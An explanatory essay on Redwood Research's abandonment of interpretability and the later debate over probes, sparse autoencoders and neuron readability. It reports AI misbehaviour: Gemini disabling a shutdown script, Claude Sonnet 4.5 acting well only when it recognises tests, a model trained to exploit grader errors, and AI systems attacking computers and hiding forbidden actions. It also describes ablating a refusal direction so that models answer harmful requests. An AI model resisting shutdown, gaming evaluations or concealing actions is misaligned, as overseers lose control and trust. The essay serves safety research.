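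Roger and colleagues' most successful technique overall used examples in which the measurements disagreed, which probably meant that something had interfered with them. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to distinguish these examples from the trusted ones, then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive. They hoped that an attempt at tampering would look similar inside the model whether it partly failed or fully succeeded.

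Another technique started from the fact that real and fake positives have identical measurements. A classifier that detects only whether every measurement is positive therefore can't separate them, so the researchers removed that information before training the probe. If **v** is the model's vector of internal values for an example, and **u** is a vector of length 1 pointing from the average example with a negative measurement to the average example without one, the new vector is

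**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u**) **u**

For example, if **u** = (1, 0), removing the component along **u** turns the vector (3, 2) into (0, 2). The researchers then trained a new probe on the trusted examples, using only the remaining components. The new probe did better than the probe for disagreeing measurements when fakes were common compared with real positives.

They scored each technique by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake. Suppose two real positives score 0.9 and 0.6, and two fakes score 0.7 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the result is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, the team also trained a probe on the true outcomes, which a developer facing real tampering would not have.

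| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | 350 million | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether a fictional AI makes its target profit or only fools the auditors | 1.4 billion | The probe for disagreeing measurements did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits, when other conditions can trigger similar ones | 7 billion | The same probe clearly beat the simple baselines |
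| Function correctness | Whether a program is right or merely passes its tests | 2 billion | The simple baselines did better than the new techniques |

The simple baselines were to train the model to predict whether all the measurements were positive, using either the trusted data alone or all the data. On the stories, some probes trained on trusted data did much worse than guessing, because they had learned something that was negatively correlated with the true outcomes in the untrusted data. The probe trained on true outcomes was almost perfect on the stories, and none of the techniques came close to it.

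It is unclear how large the remaining gap was on the diamond dataset. Roger and colleagues wrote in their discussion of the results that no technique came close to the probe trained on true outcomes, but their summary table shows four that did. Redwood's shorter account, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, agrees with the more cautious discussion and concludes that the best technique is probably useful but not robust.

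The datasets were also quite artificial. Nobody had trained an AI system to tamper with anything, and the researchers considered the diamond programs their least realistic data. Checking whether a program is correct was the task closest to a problem that developers were likely to face soon, and the new techniques didn't help with it. The dataset for this task contained no cases in which a failed attempt at tampering left strong evidence, so there was little for the most promising technique to detect.

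This benchmark shows most clearly that Redwood had kept one of its earlier goals but stopped trying to explain models in terms humans could understand. When Redwood announced REMIX, it linked interpretability to eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. Ten months later it was working on the same problem, since a model that has tampered with measurements may know something its overseers don't. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes tampering as probably the most important and tractable version of that problem. But the probes used a model's internals without explaining them. The post suggests that formal explanations might lead to better techniques, but these would be explanations that no human could read.

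The result somewhat supports Redwood's belief that simpler methods would be enough, but it doesn't test that belief directly, because the team didn't try to find a circuit for tampering and compare it with the probes. That comparison would have given better evidence about whether detailed explanations were worth the effort.

Greenblatt still thought in 2025 that the reasons for the project had been very good, but he was less happy with how he had carried it out. He had expected it to be easy, but the team took a long time to find datasets it liked. The models were weak, which made everything harder. Simple methods worked better than he had expected, which left less room for more elaborate ones to improve on them.

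Later in 2023, OpenAI published research on weak-to-strong generalization, the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Redwood argued that measurement tampering detection was more likely to be solvable and called it a promising direction. Shlegeris thought the OpenAI paper had received about a thousand times as much attention as Redwood's work, and that its methods and test cases were simpler. By then Redwood was focusing on AI control, the search for ways to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to.

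### What they think they should have done

Looking back in 2025, Shlegeris said that Redwood should have chosen to "not do interpretability, basically". He would have spent more time on how quickly AI might advance and what a plan for making it safe should look like. He thought Redwood would then have reached some of its later ideas sooner and done different research as a result. Greenblatt was less sure what the right choice would have been, but thought that avoiding interpretability was "pretty reasonable".

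Thomas was still chief executive when Redwood changed direction. Shlegeris now has that role, according to his Redwood Research staff profile, *Buck Shlegeris*. The verdict therefore comes from someone who helped lead the interpretability research and now runs the organisation that replaced it with other work. Both facts could affect his view, since people tend to judge earlier choices by later successes.

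Shlegeris also described how Redwood could have studied model internals better. In his view, its researchers should have acted "like biologists who have developed the first microscope", looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting what they saw. They could have taken simple questions about how neural networks work, tested them in the most straightforward way, and continued until they had either learned something or collected a surprising number of small results without learning anything. He would have started with the easiest experiments that nobody had run before moving on to harder ones.

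This advice about how to do interpretability can be reconciled with the view that Redwood shouldn't have done it, if simple observations were the best use of the time Redwood spent on model internals but other work would have been a better use of that time. Redwood's leaders had some idea of the alternatives then. Greenblatt remembered Shlegeris saying, while they were still working on interpretability, that he most envied research on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it.

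REMIX could have put much of the microscope idea into practice. It brought together dozens of people to study many behaviours in a small model, and Redwood wanted curiosity above all in applicants. But Redwood also planned to test every serious result with causal scrubbing, a demanding method better suited to finished explanations than to first observations. According to the critics, a significant part of what Redwood found never reached anyone outside the organisation. Not publishing more was probably a worse mistake than choosing the wrong behaviours to study, because a modest published observation may be more useful than an ambitious unpublished explanation.

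Greenblatt attributed many of the failures to poor judgement about how to run research, such as when to abandon an idea and how to try a rough version first. He recalled that the team had spent much of its time developing methods but had tested them only a little. He suspected that better researchers would have avoided some of these mistakes. He also wondered whether Redwood had since overcorrected and become too reluctant to attempt ambitious research.

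### The research or the organisation?

Redwood was in some disorder when it changed course. By the end of March 2023, about ten people, including two of the eight who wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, had left through several rounds of layoffs and other departures. Redwood had also largely given up on adversarial training, so it was leaving both of the directions it had chosen in late 2021. The critics said a lack of senior researchers was partly to blame for at least two disruptive changes of agenda, but they praised Redwood's willingness to drop work that wasn't succeeding.

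The timing suggests that the research results led to the decision. Shlegeris reported the discouraging early results on "is" and "was" in October 2022, and Redwood published its low scrubbing scores in December. The critics said staff lost their jobs as a result of each change of agenda, which would make the layoffs more an effect of the decision than a cause. Redwood also didn't break up the group involved. Three of the four REMIX organisers, Max Nadeau, Shlegeris and Thomas, wrote the tampering benchmark with two others, and researchers who had worked on path patching and adversarial training helped build early versions of its datasets.

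The results were only part of the reason Redwood left interpretability so completely. Other researchers saw the same scores and kept going, and a larger organisation might have moved most of its staff and left two or three people on the problem. Redwood was small and changed direction readily. After its first paper on AI control, Shlegeris and Greenblatt considered dissolving Redwood and joining AI companies. An organisation like that needs less evidence to abandon a line of research than one whose staff have built their careers on it.

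Redwood grew too quickly, which Thomas later called its most important error, and so it had committed more to interpretability by the time it decided to stop. If a few researchers had scored the accepted explanations before Redwood invited 30 to 50 newcomers, it would have learned much of the bad news while its commitment was still small. Instead, Redwood did both at nearly the same time. It announced REMIX five weeks before it published causal scrubbing, and gave the method as one reason to believe that so many people could work on interpretability at once.

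Shlegeris thought the original choice had also been a poor match for Redwood's abilities. He came to believe that his mathematical strengths, which had been part of the reason for the choice, mattered little in interpretability. He thought he and Greenblatt were good at deciding what to do when time is short, resources are limited and an AI company is behaving recklessly. Ambitious interpretability gives little scope for that, because it aims to understand models so well that difficult compromises become unnecessary. This reason for leaving was specific to Redwood and would have applied even if the explanations had scored better.

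## Whether Redwood's reasons hold for interpretability as a whole

In December 2023, after Redwood had moved on from interpretability, Greenblatt and Shlegeris debated their doubts about the field in writing with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated. The debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, widened the question from whether Redwood should do this research to whether anyone should expect it to work.

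The participants agreed to call research mechanistic if it worked upwards from low-level parts, such as neurons or circuits. Nanda accepted that such research was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. He and Redwood's leaders disagreed about how encouraging the results were.

Nanda reasoned that language models could have been an incomprehensible mess inside, and that induction heads and neurons that respond to French text show they aren't. Shlegeris doubted the French example, because such a neuron might do something inexplicable that happens to be needed only in French. Greenblatt added that a model probably has many French neurons, and they can't all be doing the same thing. The label "French" could then leave out much of what each one contributes. Nanda agreed that there were several, and that some mattered far more than others.

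They also agreed that a circuit like those ACDC produces is not yet an explanation, and Shlegeris wanted evidence that any description of the circuit's parts is accurate.

### Why Greenblatt asked for 99%

Shlegeris objected that scoring explanations by the share of performance they recover makes them look better than they are. GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a crude enough baseline, so an explanation of GPT-4 can score very well without explaining anything that makes GPT-4 clever.

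Greenblatt put a rough number on this. By his estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its performance on web text would perform no better than GPT-3.5. To see how that can happen, take some made-up losses. A program that knows only how common each word is has a loss of 6.00, a strong model has 2.00, and its weaker predecessor has 2.08. The predecessor's score on the scale from the crude program to the strong model is

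(6.00 − 2.08) / (6.00 − 2.00) = 98%

An explanation that recovered 90% would have a loss of 2.40, far worse than the predecessor's. It could cover only knowledge that both models share, and Greenblatt worried that the dangerous abilities would be in the part it left unexplained.

Nanda called this "a compelling point" and singled it out again at the end. He said he would be notably less optimistic if interpretability needed 99%, because he expected models to be too messy for that. But he thought the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a few crucial places where the newer model gets something right, and researchers might be able to study those directly. Shlegeris suggested testing this by choosing a task that a large model does much better than a small one, extracting an explanation from the large model, and seeing whether it can bring the small model 80% of the way to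 the large model's performance. He and Greenblatt expected any such attempt to fail.

The argument works well against anyone who offers a high percentage as reassurance. It is less convincing as a way to set a target, because average performance is a poor way to find rare behaviour, and even 99.9% would not be reassuring. If a model deceives its users on one token in a million, and an explanation that omits this adds a loss of 10 on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.00001.

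### Finding deception is easier than ruling it out

Greenblatt did not think interpretability could give strong evidence that a model wasn't scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers, even if the methods became much better. Even a complete explanation of the model would probably be an enormous program. Each step might make sense, but nobody could be sure that the steps didn't combine into scheming in some unforeseen way. He doubted that such evidence would ever change his odds that a model was scheming by more than a factor of ten.

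Reducing the odds by a factor of ten is still a large change. Someone who started with a 20% chance that a model was scheming, or odds of 1 to 4, would end up at 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. A test that did that would be very valuable to developers. Greenblatt's point was that it would not establish whether the model was scheming, and Nanda was also pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing all its features.

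Greenblatt thought that catching a scheming model was more feasible, since one good example is enough. Interpretability might help construct inputs on which the model would try to seize power. Habryka suggested the simpler method of asking a model an innocuous question and watching for activity in neurons associated with murder or deception. Greenblatt replied that a probe would probably do this better, and Shlegeris replied that one might just question the model. Nanda would also try a probe first, although he would trust a feature found inside the model somewhat more.

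Testing any of these tools is awkward because researchers have no confirmed schemers to try them on and must build their own. Shlegeris saw no fair way to build one. If the builders are limited to simple training methods, the model may be much easier to catch than a real schemer, but if they can use any method, they can design it to defeat the tools, which a real schemer might not be able to do.

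Sam Marks, who later worked on auditing at Anthropic, replied under the debate that most interpretability researchers had never relied on explaining nearly everything, even if they sometimes talked as though they had. He gave an example in which partial understanding might be enough. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model believes a statement, and the model represents both "this is true" and "humans think this is true". People label the training data, so the two always agree in that data, and a probe might learn either one. A researcher with a rough idea of how the model computes each could discard the one that depends on reasoning about people.

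Greenblatt found the idea reasonable, but not the assumption that the model's parts would separate so neatly. He could imagine 30,000 features that all looked somewhat like truth, with no clear line between the real ones and the others. He also pointed out that researchers could train several probes and check in the same way what each depends on, without dividing the whole model into features. Their exchange shifted the question from how much researchers can explain to whether a partial explanation is more useful than a method that takes less work, which has proved easier to test.

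### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the hope in late 2023 rested on sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. Researchers had found that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of its internal values and letting the directions overlap. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It takes a vector **x** of internal values and computes

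**f** = ReLU(W₁**x** + **b**₁), **x̂** = W₂**f** + **b**₂

Each entry of **f** is the strength of one feature, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and **x̂** is the attempt to rebuild **x** from the features. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. There are usually many more features than entries in **x**.

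For instance, an SAE might have three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6) perfectly from the first two, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with strength 2. The penalty is 2.8λ using the first two features and 2λ using the third, so training favours the third.

An SAE may learn a feature that matches something in the data but isn't a unit of the model's computation. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the debate, imagined a model that draws animals. Its later layers work with about fifty quantities, such as furriness and size, and have no concept of a giraffe. An SAE trained on those layers might still learn a "giraffe" feature, because one feature for each animal is sparser than fifty quantities that are always in use. In the earlier small example, the two axes could be furriness and size, and the third feature could be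 "bear".

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, answered that a language model does a huge number of things but only about one at a time, so sparse features suit it better than they suit a program that only draws animals. Marks also had some evidence from training SAEs with his collaborators on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and then on a copy with random weights. Most features of the random copy had no discernible pattern, and the most interesting ones just responded to particular tokens. SAEs therefore pick up something the model has learned, although this doesn't show that they find the variables it computes with.

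SAEs also leave a good deal out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's internal values at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported loss on a linear scale, which hid this damage because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, though the first is much worse. Nanda agreed with the point but thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do well. Bushnaq's argument is the same as Greenblatt's, with a better calculation. A study of circuits would need SAEs at several layers, which could do further damage.

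### Amodei's case and the coverage of attribution graphs

Anthropic drew more hopeful conclusions from the same tools. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. But he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems in very advanced AI. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems with models by 2027.

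Amodei argued partly from need. He thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without understanding them. That is a reason to hurry, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed. His case that it could succeed rested on recent progress. Researchers had gone from finding single features to finding circuits, which let them follow a model's steps. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin.

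Anthropic traced such steps with attribution graphs, the maps of influence between features that Goodfire later drew for the year task. Anthropic's researchers published their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025 and said the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, a graph showed only part of the mechanism.

A quarter of prompts is a different measure from a share of performance, and in some ways a more generous one, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. The result is still a large advance on the work Redwood abandoned. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, and people asked questions about it that a short rule could not answer, such as whether it plans its rhymes before writing a line of poetry. Amodei conceded that people had found only a small number of circuits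 by hand and that a model probably contains millions.

OpenAI tried the opposite approach, training models to be easier to explain. In November 2025 its researchers described small transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They removed as much as they could from each model while keeping its performance on a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and people could follow some of them completely.

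This suggests that the tangle Redwood found comes partly from how developers train models. The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. With sparse models, the objection about coverage no longer holds for tasks as simple as those at REMIX, but it still holds for any model that people are likely to use.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

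One reply to Redwood's pessimism is Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and have spent years on a problem that networks don't have. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped to assemble that evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that the two have in common.

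Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. With fewer neurons, the network's neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than many specific kinds of car. Superposition would predict that they would combine unrelated things instead.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 90% of these positive and negative sides had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some neurons seem muddled because they acquire related functions during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

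The essay presents its idea as a working hypothesis, and its main figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations get. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more formally on another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and the researchers checked whether another model could use each description to predict the neuron's behaviour.

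| Test of a neuron's description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it |
| Write new text that activates it | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Redwood's researchers had wanted tests like these. The first is easy to pass, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to, but the last is hard to pass with an uninformative label. The 73% is the figure to compare with Redwood's scores, and it is similar to the 77% that Nanda's team had reported for one attention head in 2023. The larger change is that Tigges and colleagues could produce such descriptions automatically, but the descriptions don't seem to have become much more complete.

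The 2.9% increase also looks large by Greenblatt's standard. On the made-up scale above, it would raise the strong model's loss from 2.00 to 2.06, most of the way to the predecessor's 2.08. At that point, the researchers had only deleted the weak activations and still had to explain the strong ones.

Other researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing when each neuron is active is not enough to predict what a million of them will do together. This was Greenblatt's reason for doubting that even a complete explanation could rule out scheming.

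Goodfire also sells interpretability, and all five people behind *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* work there. The idea has still attracted serious interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Independent studies, including Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with SAE features, have also found neurons more useful than their reputation suggests. If the finding holds up, Redwood's complaint that explanations cover too little will need restating, because explanations would be missing the interactions between the parts rather than the parts themselves.

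### Probes and prompts against elaborate methods

Redwood's second reason was that simpler methods usually do as well. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested this thoroughly, though it had not set out to. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping that they would give an interpretable account of any internal state. It judged its progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's internal values for a given level of sparsity, but nobody knew how useful a better score was.

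The team learned more by testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and published the results in March 2025. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, which uses all of a model's internal values and may pick up patterns that hold only in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request that were absent from their training data. Probes restricted to a handful of SAE features could match them on familiar requests but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

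By the end of that year the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI, find a measurable task on today's models to stand in for each problem, and try the simplest methods first. They would build on a new technique only if it beat prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

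One of their examples needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not both obey, although its behaviour looked like a wish to survive. When they added a sentence giving shutdown priority over everything else, the model complied every time.

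The better example for interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved impeccably in them. Jack Lindsey's team looked for a direction in its internal values that represents being tested. The recipe for such a steering vector is simple. One runs the model on two prompts that differ in the relevant respect, subtracts one set of internal values from the other, and then removes some multiple of the difference while the model works:

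**v** = **h**(test) − **h**(ordinary), **h**′ = **h** − α**v**

The model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases with the vector subtracted. Nanda and colleagues say that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, and that SAEs did not beat it despite all the effort researchers had put into them.

The 8% is not a reliable measure of what the model would do if it believed the situation was real, because subtracting a vector can have side effects, and several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests did not make it misbehave. But the 0% was plainly wrong, and testers without access to the model's internals had no good way to show it, because writing tests realistic enough to fool such a model is very hard. In 2023 Redwood had looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give a real advantage and had come up with rather artificial ones, whereas this problem was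 a natural one.

Both sides of the 2023 debate made predictions that held up. Greenblatt had predicted that simple techniques would be enough, and Nanda that partial understanding would be useful. SAEs also kept one role, because they are good at finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as features that are active when a model recognises a person or place it knows facts about. Strengthening or weakening those features makes the model invent answers or claim ignorance. A probe could not have found them, because somebody has to decide in advance what a probe should detect.

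Several questions that Nanda wanted his students to tackle in 2023 have had partial answers of this sort. He had asked whether Redwood would be impressed by a mediocre explanation of why models refuse requests if it led to a new way of making them comply. Researchers have since found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and that removing it, with the same projection Redwood used in its tampering benchmark, makes models answer harmful requests. Greenblatt replied at the time that he would be glad of the application but would not count it as much evidence for the explanation. That seems right, but in saying so he also conceded that the application matters more than the explanation.

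### What audits have needed

Redwood's third claim was that shallow understanding is enough for practical purposes. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game tested this claim. One team trained a model to have a hidden habit of exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers. Four other teams, who knew only that something was wrong, tried to find the flaw, and three succeeded. Amodei noted that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

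The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the other three had its weights and its training data. Searching the training data was a powerful method in its own right, and the game did not separate its effect from that of access to the model's internals. No team needed a circuit. The teams that used SAEs looked at which features were active and followed up the suspicious ones, which fits Greenblatt's later reading of this work. Shlegeris's objection to artificial test cases still applies, because people had put the flaw in the model.

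By 2026 Anthropic had plenty of real cases of AI misbehavior to study. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team now helps investigate such incidents, and explaining them often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

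The update, published on 3 December 2026, also gives a reason to doubt that simple outside methods will keep working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to its system card (the developer's description of a new model and its tests). OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's reasoning solved the puzzle of Gemini and the shutdown script, but it will help less with a model that reasons silently.

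This partly weakens Redwood's second claim as a forecast. Black-box methods are getting worse, so methods that use internals have more to offer, but the methods Anthropic is turning to are still not reverse-engineering. One is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages Jacobians (tables of how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly) over many positions in text to get one fixed translation for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that first sorts the internal values into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it doesn't show how the model computes them.

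### Three teams, but not three independent verdicts

Anthropic's update also announces a change from the team's earlier main aim, a long-term programme to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail. Both of the large company teams that carried on after Redwood stopped have now moved away from the programme that Redwood left.

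The three teams did not reach their similar conclusions independently. Nanda had debated the matter with Greenblatt and Shlegeris two years before his team changed direction. Conmy, the third name on the DeepMind announcement, had worked at Redwood. Another of its writers, Bilal Chughtai, had helped to show how unstable the IOI circuit's scores were. The DeepMind team said that others shared its ideas and that people in academia and AI safety had helped it reach them. Its leading example of good practice was Lindsey's work at Anthropic, so the DeepMind and Anthropic teams had also influenced each other.

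Still, Nanda had disagreed with Redwood. He had heard its full argument, found part of it compelling, and then spent a year testing the most promising alternative. When he changed his mind, he cited results that did not exist in 2023. His sceptical conclusion carries more weight because he had tried to refute it. Anthropic had invested even more, and its stated reasons draw little on Redwood's. It mentions real incidents and silent reasoning, not low scores for explanations.

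All three teams also reacted to models becoming capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways. This gave interpretability researchers something more urgent to study than how GPT-2 small compares two years. In 2022 Redwood could not have done most of what DeepMind now recommends, because the models needed for that work did not yet exist.

### Out of reach, too slow, or wrong for Redwood

Nothing since 2023 has shown that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say that near-complete explanations still feel far out of reach and that SAE errors show no sign of going away, but they can't rule out success with more time and investment, and they don't want everyone to stop. OpenAI's sparse models and the work on neurons are two reasons to keep the question open. If anything, the case for impossibility has weakened since Greenblatt gave up on "is" and "was", because much of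 what looked messy then may have come from the choice of method.

The evidence that interpretability is too slow is stronger. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values work that could be useful in two to five. Lindsey's time horizon is even shorter. Amodei's argument assumed that interpretability was in a race with AI capabilities, and his forecast of five to ten years for a reliable scan extended well past the date when he feared extremely capable systems would arrive. However, his goal for 2027 was to detect most problems, which a team can pursue with probes and lenses. Anthropic has changed its methods more than it has changed that goal.

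How slow the work is depends on who does it, though. REMIX needed dozens of people because explaining behaviours one at a time took so much labour. The agents in Goodfire's study now describe neurons without residents, and Cammarata wants to use agents to run experiments on whole networks. If checking an explanation comes to take as little labour as proposing one, a programme that was far too slow in 2023 might not be in 2027. Causal scrubbing, or something like it, would then be more useful than it was at REMIX, because someone would have to decide which of a great many machine-written explanations to believe.

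The remaining possibility is that interpretability didn't suit Redwood, and this seems to explain a good part of the departure. DeepMind's researchers reached many of the same conclusions but stayed in the field, because they thought people used to working with a model's internals have skills that safety research needs. Lindsey's team often starts by trying things out on a new model and following whatever looks odd, which is close to what Shlegeris later wished Redwood had done. That team had early access to the most capable models in the world, while Redwood had GPT-2 small and a few models it had trained itself. Redwood's leaders were also more interested in what to do if nobody ever understood the models.
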